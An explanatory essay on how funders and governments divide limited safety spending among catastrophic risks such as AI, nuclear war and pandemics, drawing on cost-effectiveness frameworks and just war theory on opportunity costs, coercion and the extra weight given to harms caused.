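# Dividing limited safety spending among AI and other catastrophic risks, and whether the nature of the response matters

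## How a limited safety budget is compared across catastrophic threats

A pandemic worse than COVID-19, a nuclear war, a loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence or an asteroid strike could kill millions of people or end civilisation. No government or charitable fund has enough money to deal fully with all of these dangers, so money spent on one is unavailable for the others. *Global existential risks* (2023), by the Canadian government's foresight unit, Policy Horizons Canada, reduces the debate to the single question of how governments should use limited attention and money when threats differ in likelihood and timing. Most methods for answering it are based on the size of a danger and the cost of reducing it. Philosophers who write about war also ask what a protective measure does to people, and whether those people agreed to it.

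Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that helps entrepreneurs give money away, runs a fund for global catastrophic risks. The fund granted about $1.67 million to ten projects in 2025, according to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* (2025). The Center for a New American Security received $250,000 for unofficial talks on AI governance among experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Pacific Forum received the same amount for a dialogue on nuclear weapons among American, Russian and Chinese experts. Suppose the fund had only one $250,000 grant to give, and a third applicant wanted it for pandemic preparedness, such as sequencing the genetic material in a city's waste water to detect a new virus before hospitals fill. The fund would have to turn down two of the three proposals, even though all three are reasonable.

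The opportunity cost of spending money is the value of the best available alternative the spender gives up. Suppose that, of the three proposals, the waste-water project would save 30 lives in expectation (the number of deaths averted, weighted by the chance of averting them), the AI talks 25 and the nuclear talks 20. The opportunity cost of funding the AI talks is then 30 lives, not the 50 from both alternatives combined, because the money could have bought only one of them. On these figures, funding the AI talks would be a mistake even though they would do good. The fund could also keep the money. It took in about $8.25 million during 2025, far more than it granted, and held about $7.5 million that December.

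### Which disasters count

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would kill millions of people or do comparable damage worldwide. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, for instance under a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Usage varies. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* limits "existential risk" to extinction and defines "global catastrophic risk" as anything that would significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) requires a threat to the lives of a large part of humanity, across several continents. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours estimates in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* that COVID-19 most likely killed over 20 million people. That death toll meets a threshold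 of millions but not the Foundation's definition, because it is only about a quarter of one per cent of the world's population.

How a funder defines catastrophe can change where money goes before anyone has looked at a project. 80,000 Hours compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second war is about 1% worse if only people now alive count, but enormously worse if all the generations that would never exist count too, and a funder who counts them will want to spend mainly on preventing extinction. An essay from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, puts the probability of outright extinction far below that of lesser global catastrophes for every risk its author knows of, with the possible exception of advanced AI. If that is right, a funder who counts only extinction already leans towards AI, while one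 who also counts disasters that kill fifty million people has a wider range of risks to consider.

Some critics reject the emphasis on existential risk altogether. According to a 2023 Policy Horizons Canada paper, they argue that most of the familiar existential risks, except large-scale nuclear war, are too improbable or too distant to justify large sums, and that present problems such as climate change and inequality should come first. New evidence can overturn the part of this argument that rests on probabilities. Another concern in the paper, that present crises may weaken the institutions that would have to deal with later ones, does not depend on probabilities in the same way.

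### Why the largest risk may not deserve the next dollar

In 2022 the US Congress ordered the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal disaster agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk, with a report every ten years. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, Congress wanted six dangers covered: AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers the same six and estimates their likelihood and consequences where its researchers thought this feasible. A minister can learn from such a report which danger is largest, but not where to spend the next million dollars, because that depends on what the money would change.

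Economists call the good done by the next unit of money its marginal cost-effectiveness, which can differ greatly from the average good done by all the money so far. Suppose a programme has spent $100 million and saved 10,000 lives, an average of $10,000 a life, but has already reached nearly everyone who is easy to reach. The next million might save only 20 people, at $50,000 each. A newer programme with a worse average may save more lives with that million. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the example of childhood vaccination, which is among the most effective things anyone has done for global health, so governments and big foundations already pay for much of it.

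The usual test for finding good marginal uses has three parts: scale, neglectedness and tractability. Coefficient Giving drew up the first version, and 80,000 Hours later turned it into a product of three terms:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

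The intermediate quantities cancel, so the product is exactly the thing a funder wants to know. The opening term is scale, the good that would come of solving the whole problem. Next comes tractability, which this version of the framework calls solvability: the share of the remaining problem that a doubling of effort would solve. The last term is neglectedness, and it is large when current spending is small, since a dollar is then a bigger proportional addition. To keep the arithmetic easy, 80,000 Hours scores each term on a logarithmic scale on which two points mean a factor of ten, and adds the scores. Here are two invented threats, scored with its published tables:

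| | Larger, crowded threat | Smaller, neglected threat |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in extinction risk if solved | 1% (14 points) | 0.1% (12 points) |
| Current yearly spending | $10 billion (2 points) | $10 million (8 points) |
| Share solved by doubling the effort | 1% (4 points) | 1% (4 points) |
| Total | 20 points | 24 points |

A difference of four points represents a factor of a hundred. The neglected threat is a tenth as large but receives a thousandth as much money, so an extra dollar spent on it does a hundred times as much good.

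This result assumes diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, and 80,000 Hours thinks it most likely that progress grows with the logarithm of spending. If so, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent, so it falls to a tenth when spending is ten times higher. Finding the best split of a whole budget requires a fuller model of how returns fall in each area as spending rises. Low tractability can cancel the advantage of a neglected problem. Ageing is behind almost two thirds of the world's ill health, and very few institutes work on its causes, but many scientists think it extremely hard to prevent. Nuclear funders also test for tractability. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026), issued with several other funders, requires every applicant to show a credible path from the proposed activity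 to reduced nuclear danger.

The scores are less trustworthy for small sums, where the logarithmic curve is doubtful. Founders Pledge says most promising projects in nuclear risk reduction need more money than a single funder can provide, so it helped found the group behind that call. In its first round, the group received nearly 500 applications and chose 12, for a total of $5.44 million, averaging about $450,000 each. If a project needs a minimum amount of funding to work, the first $250,000 may achieve almost nothing and the next $250,000 a great deal, which is the reverse of the diminishing returns that a logarithmic curve implies.

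How neglected a threat looks also depends on whether one counts only philanthropy or all spending. 80,000 Hours puts philanthropic spending at $6–10 billion a year on climate change and $1 billion on pandemic prevention, a ratio of at most ten to one. For all spending, it gives $1.6 trillion on climate and probably under $10 billion on preventing the worst pandemics, which is more than 160 to one. 80,000 Hours also warns that people can make a cause look neglected by defining it narrowly. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* puts philanthropy for catastrophic biosecurity at tens or low hundreds of millions of dollars a year, well below the $1 billion for pandemic prevention, presumably because the category is narrower. It gives only $1–4 million a year for backchannel diplomacy involving the United States. Some projects also fit more than one category, such as the US–Chinese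 talks on AI and biosecurity that the Founders Pledge fund supported with a 2025 grant. Errors of this size may not change which of two threats is more neglected when spending differs a hundredfold, but a threefold difference is too small to decide a grant.

### How bad the threat is, and what the response is like

People who argue about priorities often conflate how bad a threat is with what the response to it is like. The first depends on how many people the threat endangers, how severely, and with what probability. The second depends on how well the response works, whom it harms, and whether the people it acts on have agreed to it. A terrible threat does not make every response acceptable, and a lesser threat may have a remedy so cheap and harmless that it should come first. The three-part test only partly covers the response. Tractability includes how well a response works, and an analyst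 can subtract the deaths a measure causes from the deaths it prevents, but the formula leaves out consent.

Responses differ in whether they are coercive or consensual and in how much harm they do. A response is coercive if someone imposes it on people or states without their agreement, by penalty, compulsion or force, and consensual if those it acts on have agreed to it. Some responses of each kind reduce the danger with little harm, while others seriously harm people in the process.

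During the Cold War, political leaders negotiated cuts in their stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction, which Founders Pledge cites as a past success. This measure was consensual and did little harm. If a government paid a willing laboratory to breed a more contagious virus for testing vaccines, the response would be consensual but harmful, because a leak would kill people in the surrounding city who never agreed to the risk. A coercive measure can also be nearly harmless. 80,000 Hours recounts that *The Guardian* ordered segments of smallpox DNA by post in 2006. A law that fined suppliers of synthetic DNA for failing to check every order for dangerous sequences would be coercive, but would cause them little more than some delay and expense. An air strike on a foreign weapons laboratory would be both coercive and harmful if it also killed people living nearby.

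Coercion and lethality are easy to confuse because the standard comparisons change both at once. A war looks worse than a voluntary vaccination campaign, but it is both more coercive and more lethal, so the comparison cannot show which feature makes the difference. Separating them requires less familiar cases, such as a voluntary but dangerous contract and a coercive but harmless law.

### When harming some people to protect others is justified

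The most developed account of when it is right to harm some people in order to protect others comes from the ethics of war, and for that reason a theory of war bears on safety spending. Jonathan Parry's *War and Moral Consistency* sets out the traditional conditions. Six concern the decision to start a war:

- Just cause: the war must aim to prevent or put right a grave enough wrong, such as an invasion or, more controversially, a genocide abroad.
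- Proportionality: the harm of the war must not be excessive beside the good it does.
- Last resort: no less harmful means would achieve the just end.
- Right intention: the just cause must be the real aim, and no cover for another.
- Reasonable prospect of success: the war must have a fair chance of achieving its just cause.
- Legitimate authority: a state, a coalition or another body of the right kind must declare the war and fight it.

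Three more govern the fighting itself:

- Discrimination: soldiers may attack enemy combatants but not civilians.
- Proportionality: incidental harm to civilians must not be excessive beside the military advantage.
- Necessity: of the available ways to reach a military goal, soldiers must choose the one that does least harm.

Whether this reasoning applies to quarantines or technology rules depends on whether war has its own moral rules, which just war theorists dispute. Some think war has more permissive rules because political communities wage it. If they are right, we can infer little about civilian policy from what is permitted in war. Many contemporary philosophers instead judge killing in war by the same standards as any other killing. On their view, the reasoning should also apply to civilian policy, since it doesn't depend on anything specific to war.

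Parry describes two justifications that these philosophers rely on. In one of his cases, a passer-by can divert a boulder away from five innocent people, but it will then kill one innocent person. Most people think she may do it because saving five outweighs the one person's right not to be killed. This is a lesser-evil justification. In the other case, two men have pushed the boulder to murder someone, and diverting it kills them instead. Saving one life at the expense of two can't be justified as the lesser evil. If this is permissible, it is because the men made themselves liable to harm by creating the threat. The distinction matters for safety measures because the people they harm have often done nothing to create the danger. The neighbours of the bombed laboratory are not liable to harm, so only a lesser-evil justification could cover their deaths, and that requires a good much greater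 than the harm.

The last resort condition for a just war requires comparing the war with other ways of meeting the same danger. A separate objection to war is that the money might save more lives if the state spent it against a different danger, and none of the traditional conditions clearly covers this objection.

### What a funder can do and what a government can do

Private funders mostly pay for work that people take part in voluntarily. The ten grants that Founders Pledge made in 2025, for example, went to talks, research, journalism, training and work on government capacity. Other pooled funds work in the same way and on a similar scale. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, which is closing in 2026, has granted a little over $3.5 million from more than 2,000 donors since 2022. These funders choose largely among voluntary measures, so they can make most of the decision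 by comparing scale, neglectedness and tractability. Their grants can still contribute to coercion indirectly. Founders Pledge pays for AI policy advocacy, which, if it succeeds, may lead to a law with penalties.

Besides spending money, a government can tax, license, quarantine, conscript and bomb. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Health and Human Services, the Attorney General and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, among others, to help with the American risk assessment, and between them they are involved in using most of these powers. This wider choice makes budgets a misleading guide to cost. A DNA-screening law, for example, would cost the treasury the salaries of some inspectors, while suppliers and their customers would pay for the rest. An official who counts only public money will nearly always find compulsion cheap, because most of its cost falls on the people compelled.

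## What just war theory says about money that could save lives elsewhere

Just war theorists have written a great deal about the killing in war but very little about what else the public money spent on it could have done. In *War and poverty* (2017), the political theorist Kieran Oberman argues that an otherwise acceptable war can be unjust because the state should have relieved poverty instead.

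His figures date from 2008 to 2015, when the most cost-effective anti-poverty programmes could save a life for as little as $3,000 to $4,000. The American government estimated that Afghanistan cost it $444 billion between 2001 and 2009 and Iraq $806 billion, and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Linda Bilmes predicted that Iraq alone would eventually cost $3 trillion. The 2011 intervention in Libya cost the United States only $1.1 billion and Britain £212 million. At $4,000 a life, the American share of the Libyan intervention would have saved 275,000 people. Diminishing returns would make the real number lower, but even at $40,000 a life the money would have saved 27,500.

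### When forgone aid makes a war disproportionate

In Oberman's main example, State A has lost its harvest and must import food to prevent a famine. A neighbour then seizes a worthless strip of its land. State A could win the strip back with its outdated army, but a thousand of its citizens would die. Its ministers suggest buying modern equipment, which would make the war quick and nearly bloodless. The equipment is so expensive that State A would have no money left for food, and a million people would starve. When theorists judge proportionality, they usually count only the death and destruction that the fighting causes, so the war with the outdated army would fail their test and the war with modern equipment would pass. Oberman finds this absurd, because if a thousand deaths are too many for the strip, a million are too.

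But he counts a lost opportunity against a war only if the state had a duty to take it. A rich State B could spend its war budget on a new television for everyone in the world, but it has no duty to do so, and its war takes nothing from the people who never get one. State A's citizens, by contrast, are entitled to food. Poverty makes a war disproportionate when the state has a duty to relieve it, cannot both relieve it and fight without breaching some other duty, and by fighting would leave so many people in need that this harm and the war's direct harm together outweigh the war's benefits.

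Most philosophers who had considered the idea before Oberman dismissed it. Thomas Hurka denied that the 1991 Gulf War would have been disproportionate even if the money would have done more good as development aid to Africa. Jeff McMahan and Robert McKim held that the war would not have become unjust even if aid would have saved more people than lived in Kuwait. Oberman thinks they were rejecting a different claim, that states must always do the most good they can, which is far more demanding than a duty to relieve poverty. David Mellow came closer to Oberman's position, but he reported a common view that elected leaders may spend public money largely as they see fit. Oberman replies that the authority to make a decision doesn't make the decision right, so a president with the authority to go to war can still wrong the people who needed that money for food.

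Oberman argues that even a rich country may have to choose between war and aid. If people need only make moderate sacrifices for others, a government may only tax them moderately for the sake of others, and many wars draw on that same limited revenue. He calls a war altruistic if its best justification is that it protects people other than the taxpayers who fund it. The wars in Kosovo and Libya fit this definition. He thinks the war in Afghanistan does too, because terrorism put the average American at so little risk that a self-interested taxpayer would not have paid for it. His argument depends on there being a single limit for all altruistic taxation. Someone who thinks a government may tax its people more heavily to stop a massacre than to cure malaria will reject it, unless Oberman can show that the two kinds of rescue matter equally.

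He makes a further argument about wars that voters are happy to pay for. A man escaping from a burning building sees a baby and a caged parrot. Carrying either would put his own life at risk, so he may leave both behind. If he takes the risk but saves only the parrot, he has acted wrongly, because the risk was his only excuse for leaving the baby. Citizens who willingly pay for an altruistic war may likewise lose their excuse for not spending the same amount on poverty when that would do more good, even if they prefer the war.

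### Whether saving other people counts as an alternative to war

Oberman's other argument is about the condition of last resort. Uniacke, who defends this condition as distinct from proportionality, points out that a claim that force is necessary is incomplete unless it says what the force is necessary for. Theorists usually have in mind a particular threat to particular people. Hurka (2008), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, allows that an alternative may achieve less than war would. He subtracts each option's harms from its benefits and counts war as a last resort only if it has the best net result. Diplomacy, for example, can do harm if it fails, because it may give an aggressor time to arm and make the eventual war bloodier. But diplomacy is still a way of dealing with the same aggression.

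*Killing and Rescuing* (Oberman 2020) considers a rescuer who can save only one of two strangers. Attacker is about to murder Victim, and the rescuer can prevent this only by killing Attacker. Hiker has a snake bite and will die unless the rescuer drives her to hospital immediately. On the standard view, as the paper defines it, only an alternative that saves the same people from the same threat can make a killing unnecessary. Driving Hiker to hospital does nothing for Victim, so killing Attacker is necessary. Oberman's revised view also counts alternatives that save the same people, or different people, from a different threat. The rescuer has no special tie to Victim, and on this view killing Attacker could be justified because it saves a life. She can also save a life by driving Hiker to hospital, so she doesn't need to kill anyone.

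This is hard on Victim, who dies so that a stranger can live. Another of Oberman's cases avoids that difficulty because both threats are to the same person. Victim has had a stroke that will paralyse her left side unless the rescuer injects a drug at once, and Attacker is about to inject a poison that will paralyse her right side. The rescuer has time to give the drug or to kill Attacker, but not both. If Victim doesn't mind which side is paralysed, killing Attacker achieves nothing that the drug would not. The case is good evidence against requiring the alternative to killing to avert the same threat. But it doesn't show that rescuing one person can substitute for rescuing another. For that, Oberman also needs the premise that the rescuer has no reason to favour one stranger over another.

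The same reasoning applies to a state considering war to protect a million foreigners from their own government. Its just end could be described as protecting those people from violent repression by that government, or as protecting the lives and basic wellbeing of up to a million people. Oberman's test is whether the detail that separates the two descriptions is itself worth a war. For example, if a country's end were to recover its land courageously, diplomacy could never achieve it. But nobody should fight a war to display courage, so courage doesn't belong in the description. Oberman argues that the victims' nationality and the kind of danger they face don't belong in it either, when the intervening state has no special tie to the victims. If so, poverty relief that protects a million people elsewhere is a real alternative to the war.

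Oberman doesn't extend this to every war of self-defence. A country has special reason to care about its own territory, and poverty relief cannot deter an invader, win back land or preserve political independence. The war in Afghanistan is harder to defend if its purpose was to protect American lives. Oberman cites a 2011 estimate that poverty accounts for 4.5% of American deaths, or more than 100,000 a year. The yearly chance that a terrorist will kill a given American is about one in 3.5 million, or fewer than a hundred deaths a year. On those figures, the government could have protected more Americans by spending the money at home. He leaves open whether the war had other purposes, such as law enforcement or punishment.

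A war can fail one of Oberman's tests and pass the other. State A's quick war is disproportionate, but it may still be a last resort, because feeding people doesn't recover land. A very rich state might be able to afford both a cheap humanitarian war and all the aid it owes, but choose only to fight. The war doesn't prevent the aid, so the forgone aid doesn't make it disproportionate. Oberman still calls the war unnecessary, because the state could have saved as many people peacefully. If the state did both, the war could be necessary, because it would save additional people. Oddly, this means two states could fight identical wars for the same reasons, and only the one that also paid for the aid would be justified.

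### Whether murder victims have priority over the sick

Both of Oberman's arguments become much weaker if saving someone from a killer is far more important than saving someone from a disease. He imagines a rescuer who can save either 100 people from an arson attack or 101 people from a fire started by lightning, and he thinks she should clearly save the 101. Causing harm may well be worse than allowing it, but that principle mainly applies to someone deciding whether to harm people, and it doesn't obviously apply to a rescuer choosing whom to save.

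Victor Tadros, a philosopher of criminal law, reaches a similar conclusion with an example about children who have HIV. Some caught it by misfortune, and an evil man deliberately infected the others. Tadros thinks it would be abhorrent for a doctor to give the man's victims drugs first, and worse still to treat fewer children to favour them. He adds that injustice lies behind almost all humanitarian disasters anyway, through bad institutions, exploitation or support for dictators. Peter Singer likewise holds that if the same resources would save many more people from poverty than from genocide, they should go to the victims of poverty. McMahan agrees that deliberate violations are not so much worse than other harms that preventing them justifies saving far fewer people.

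These cases compare victims who suffer the same harm, so they are a fair test of whether a murderer's intention matters in itself. A genocide may also destroy a community, terrorise the survivors and encourage other regimes to do the same, and an analyst should count these further harms. Oberman allows for benefits of war beyond the lives it saves, including deterrence. Whether they could make war as good a use of money as medical aid depends on how many more lives the aid would save. Tadros cites an estimate by the political scientist Benjamin Valentino that medical aid saves about 3,000 times as many lives per dollar as military intervention. If that is even roughly right, medical aid would still do about 300 times as much good per dollar if each life saved from violence counted ten times.

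### McMahan's separate principle

In *Proportionate Defense*, McMahan accepts that lost opportunities can make a war wrong, but he denies that proportionality or necessity explains why. He defines necessity as a comparison between an act of defence and other ways of avoiding the same harm, and proportionality as a comparison between that act and doing nothing to prevent the harm. But a state that does nothing to prevent a harm will still be doing something else, and it is not obvious which alternative should be the baseline. If the baseline is whatever the state would most likely have done, a state that would otherwise have committed genocide could call almost any less deadly war proportionate.

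Hurka proposed comparing the war with the least beneficial alternative that morality permits. McMahan replies with the example of a state whose least beneficial permissible alternative is to collect debts from poor countries. Going to war would distract the state from collecting them, and the relief to those countries would then help to justify the deaths of bystanders in the war, which seems arbitrary. He concludes that proportionality covers only the good and bad effects that the defence itself causes.

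McMahan's own example is a state that can afford either a just humanitarian war, which would save 10,000 people from wrongful killing, or the eradication of a disease, which would save 100,000. He says that even if the war is necessary and proportionate, it is arguably impermissible because the state ought to save the additional 90,000 people, especially since the war would kill bystanders and soldiers while the health programme would cost only money. This could be true even if the state were free to do neither. He is less confident here than Oberman is about the parrot, because the two projects help entirely different people. He finds the duty plausible only when the difference in lives saved is very large and there is no other reason, such as a special relationship, to favour the smaller group. If the duty exists, just war theory needs a new principle for wars that prevent a state from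 pursuing more important goals.

In State A's case the disagreement is mostly about labels, since McMahan would presumably also condemn a war that left a million people to starve. The disagreement matters in practice when the numbers are close. Suppose a war would save 10,000 people and an equally expensive health programme would save 11,000. Oberman's revised last resort condition would rule out the war, because the programme achieves the same end without killing anybody. McMahan's principle might not, because the difference in lives saved is small.

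McMahan doesn't want to put the principle into law. He thinks it would be futile and even counterproductive to hold a state legally liable for a war only because it could have done more good elsewhere.

### Comparing threats and responses together

The political philosopher James Pattison argued in 2020 that earlier writers had concentrated on dangers and paid too little attention to responses. He uses "threat-specific considerations" for the morally relevant features of a danger and "measure-specific considerations" for those of a response, such as whether the people it is meant to help consent to it.

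In Pattison's example, France can send troops to Burkina Faso to weaken a terrorist group that threatens France, or offer money to the parties behind mass atrocities in South Sudan so that they stop killing and negotiate. It can afford only one. The ground operation would probably kill several innocent civilians. If French ministers first decide which threat is more serious, choose the terrorists, and only then look for the best way to fight them, they will never compare the ground operation with the peaceful option in South Sudan. Pattison therefore objects to any principle of opportunity costs that ministers apply before they consider the means.

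In a hypothetical case, one danger threatens 50,000 people, and the best available response is an invasion that would save 15,000 of them and kill 4,000 bystanders. Another threatens 20,000 people, and a vaccine would save 18,000 of them. A government that starts by choosing the larger danger would end up invading, even though the vaccine would save more people without killing anyone. Pattison's remedy, which he calls holistic necessity, is to compare a war simultaneously with other responses to the same threat and with responses to other threats.

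Pattison compares the threats using World Health Organization estimates for 2016. Ischaemic heart disease caused 16.6% of deaths worldwide, stroke 10.2%, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease 5.3% and lower respiratory infections 5.2%. All violence combined caused 2.6%. Self-harm accounted for more than half of those violent deaths, at 793,000, while violence between individuals killed 477,000 people and war and similar conflict killed 184,000. He infers that even a state determined to reduce violence should look at mental health and domestic violence before foreign wars.

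The figures describe an ordinary year, so they are a poor guide to rare catastrophes. A one per cent yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills 100 million people amounts to a million expected deaths a year, but the statistics for a year without such a war include none of them. Pattison does include nuclear annihilation and supervolcanoes among the dangers that compete for a state's resources. Counting expected deaths would raise the priority of preventing nuclear war, which is a reason for diplomacy or safer arsenals at least as much as for fighting.

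Pattison insists that his objection rests on states' duties, not simply on doing the most good. States have duties to help people beyond their borders, which few states fulfil, and duties not to harm. A war nearly always kills innocent people, while health programmes can save many and harm very few. Spending the money on health therefore lets a state help more people and avoid wronging those its army would have killed. Pattison doesn't put a number on how much extra weight the killing should get.

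### Pacifism for the foreseeable future

Pattison then asks whether opportunity costs rule out war altogether. He examines contingent pacifism, the view that wars may have been permissible in the past and might be again in some distant future, but that none is permissible now or in any reasonably foreseeable circumstances. To support this conclusion, he adds opportunity costs to the older objections that wars have terrible consequences, kill people who have done nothing wrong, and usually have better alternatives. He defines war as international conflict with at least 1,000 battlefield deaths, which excludes smaller uses of force such as a drone strike or a raid on a foreign AI project, although he thinks several of his arguments may apply to those too.

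One objection is that a pacifist country invites attack. Pattison replies that sanctions, prosecutions and expulsion from international bodies can also deter, and that his pacifism forbids fighting wars, not keeping an army, so a state could maintain forces as a threat and bluff about using them. This answer is weak because a rival that learned of the policy would have little reason to fear the army, and a democracy would find it hard to keep the policy secret.

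Others object that only war can protect certain goods, such as territory or political independence. Pattison thinks peaceful measures often protect them as well or better, and that disease also makes it hard for a community to govern itself. Where war would protect them better, he expects the gain to be smaller than the gain in people's health from spending the same money on that instead. He goes further than Oberman, who lets a state fight for a just end that poverty relief cannot achieve. Pattison also relied on a forecast that large offensives by states were unlikely. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is strong evidence against that forecast. A country in Ukraine's position can hardly protect its people by moving its defence budget to hospitals that the invader may soon control.

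A related objection is that security has to come first, because clinics and schools cannot operate in the middle of a war. Pattison answers that poverty also leads to conflict, that disease kills many people in countries already at peace, and that outsiders often fail to end the fighting. The objection does hold in some places. If an intervention would let a vaccination campaign reach a region, the lives saved by the vaccines count among its benefits. Those lives are not a reason to intervene where the campaign could already work, and they should be discounted by the chance that the intervention fails. Tadros notes that the record of building just institutions through war is not especially good.

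States may also owe more to their own citizens than to foreigners. Oberman points out that this favours war only when the war would protect citizens and the money would otherwise help foreigners. But the money might also save citizens at home. Pattison cites a study which found that up to 44,000 Americans a year died for lack of health insurance, far more than Iraq or the Taliban seemed likely to kill. He also distinguishes helping one's own people from harming others for their sake. A father may save his own child before a stranger's, but he may not kill two other children to save her.

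Philosophers still dispute how much extra weight a government may give its own citizens' lives. McMahan argued that Israel's invasion of Gaza was unjust even if Israeli lives get special weight, and Lucas (2025), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Israel's Invasion of Gaza*, criticises McMahan's treatment of duties to compatriots. That exchange concerns civilian deaths rather than forgone spending, but the more weight a government may give its citizens' lives, the fewer foreign aid programmes will outweigh a war in their defence.

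### When the money would not go to the better use

Pattison does accept one reply, that parliaments and voters often support a war against a vivid threat but would refuse to spend the same money on preventing disease abroad. He cites an estimate that America's wars after the September 11 attacks had cost $5.9 trillion by 2019, and thinks it highly unlikely that Congress would have approved anything close to that for global poverty and health. A leader in this position may be choosing between a war and doing nothing. If so, she has no opportunity to save more lives with the money, and the war can be permissible if it does more good than inaction. Pattison calls these circumstances highly nonideal and holds that wars are justified only in them.

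He counts an option as unavailable only if it lies outside the leader's official powers, for instance because the law requires the legislature's approval and the legislature will not give it. Being unpopular doesn't make an option unavailable. And while the leader may have acted rightly, the legislators and voters who blocked the better option still deserve blame. Tadros, by contrast, thinks that most humanitarian wars remain wrong when the money could have saved more people, but that international law should perhaps allow them because banning them would not make states spend the money on medicine.

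Whether a war takes money from the poor depends on what governments would have done with the money had there been no war. In the case of Libya, Oberman notes that several governments approved the intervention while cutting anti-poverty programmes, supposedly for lack of funds. If they were telling the truth, the war took money from the poor. Pattison thinks it highly likely that the British and American publics and legislatures would have refused to spend the same money on a significant increase in aid, in which case the poor lost nothing. Neither gives budget records that would settle the matter.

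Only some decision-makers can also use this reply. A defence minister who cannot legally move money to the health ministry can say that vaccines were never among her options. The legislature that sets both budgets, much like the man who carried out the parrot, has no such defence, because only its own unwillingness stops it from moving the money.

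## How harm, coercion and consent change a ranking of responses

A legislature that can move money between budgets must still decide how much it matters that a measure harms or coerces people. Suppose it has $100 million, enough for one project against a virus that may escape from badly run laboratories abroad. Option A sends soldiers to seize the laboratories. It averts 1,000 expected deaths from the virus, but the fighting kills 100 people who live nearby. Option B pays for safety equipment at laboratories that agree to inspections. It averts 800 expected deaths and causes none.

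If the legislators subtract the deaths that each option causes, A wins by 900 to 800. But they might think the 100 deaths should count for more because their own soldiers would cause them. Or they might think it wrong to kill 100 uninvolved people for this purpose, and rule A out whatever the totals. So the nature of a response can enter a ranking as an ordinary harm, as a harm with extra weight, or as a constraint that removes the option.

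### How much extra weight it takes to change the choice

The harm weight, w, is the number of deaths prevented needed to balance one death caused. A is worth 1,000 − 100w, and B is worth 800 whatever the weight. They tie at w = 2, and B ranks higher at any greater weight.

A and B tie when w is two, because A saves 200 more people than B but kills 100. A is better than doing nothing at any weight below ten, because it saves ten people for every one it kills. A minister who sets w at five and compares A only with inaction will send the soldiers, even though by her own standard A is worth 500 and B 800. She would avoid this mistake if she compared the war with every other use of the money, as Pattison proposes.

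These sums also assume that A works. If the raid may fail and the neighbours die either way, A is worth 1,000p − 100w, where p is its chance of success. If B is certain to deliver its 800, A needs at least a 90% chance of success to match it at equal weights, 95% at w = 1.5, and 100% at w = 2. Lowering A's chance of success by 10 percentage points therefore reduces its value as much as the ethical choice to raise w from 1 to 2.

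### When the opportunity cost changes

A third option, C, is a stockpile of masks that harms nobody and averts 500 deaths. At equal weights, the opportunity cost of choosing B is the 900 lives that A would have saved on balance. B saves only 800, so choosing it is a mistake. If A is impermissible, C is the best alternative to B, and the opportunity cost of choosing B falls to 500 lives.

| How A's 100 deaths count | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Opportunity cost of choosing A | Opportunity cost of choosing B |
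|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 900 | 800 | 500 | 800 | 900 |
| w = 1.5 | 850 | 800 | 500 | 800 | 850 |
| w = 3 | 700 | 800 | 500 | 800 | 700 |
| w = 6 | 400 | 800 | 500 | 800 | 500 |
| A is forbidden | – | 800 | 500 | 800 | 500 |

The opportunity cost of choosing A is 800 in every row, because A's methods don't affect what B would have achieved. A moral objection to A changes only the judgment of A itself. The opportunity cost of choosing B changes with w, but only while A is the best alternative to B. Once w passes five, C becomes the best alternative, and increasing w further makes no difference. If A had been worth less than C from the start, forbidding A would not have changed the opportunity cost of choosing B.

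One could object that a forbidden option is still available, since the legislators could vote for it. A consequentialist will say that they sacrificed 100 lives by refusing A, because they saved 800 people when they could have saved 900. People who accept the constraint will deny that the legislators were ever entitled to save those extra lives by choosing A. They can point to a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. Few would say she sacrificed five lives by refusing. An analyst who doesn't want to settle the dispute can report both figures.

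### Where extra weight and constraints come from

Consequentialists judge a choice only by its outcome, so most of them set w at one. They can still consider how a measure works, because force has effects of its own. If the raid led other governments to hide their laboratories, and that secrecy led to 150 deaths, A's total would fall to 750 and B would rank higher even with w at one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that some consequentialists also count the violation of a right as bad in itself. They want as few violations as possible, no matter who commits them, so they may still prefer A. Suppose terrorists were about to release the virus, so that every death from it would be a murder. The deaths A averts would then get the same extra weight as the deaths it causes, and A would still rank above B.

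Deontologists judge choices by something other than their outcomes, and most familiar forms of deontology hold that some choices are wrong however much good they do. On this view, we have a duty not to kill, rather than a duty to minimize the number of killings. Critics find this paradoxical because it can forbid one killing that would prevent ten. Deontologists usually answer that each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions. That answer can seem self-absorbed when an official lets other people die to avoid doing wrong herself.

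The belief that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it most directly supports a weight, w, above one. Warren Quinn, whose view appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, holds that it takes much more to override a person's right not to be harmed than to override a claim to be protected. In a case from Frances Kamm, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could turn it towards five others. If w were one, either choice would be equally acceptable. Kamm thinks the bystander clearly must not turn it, which implies that w is more than one, but not how much more.

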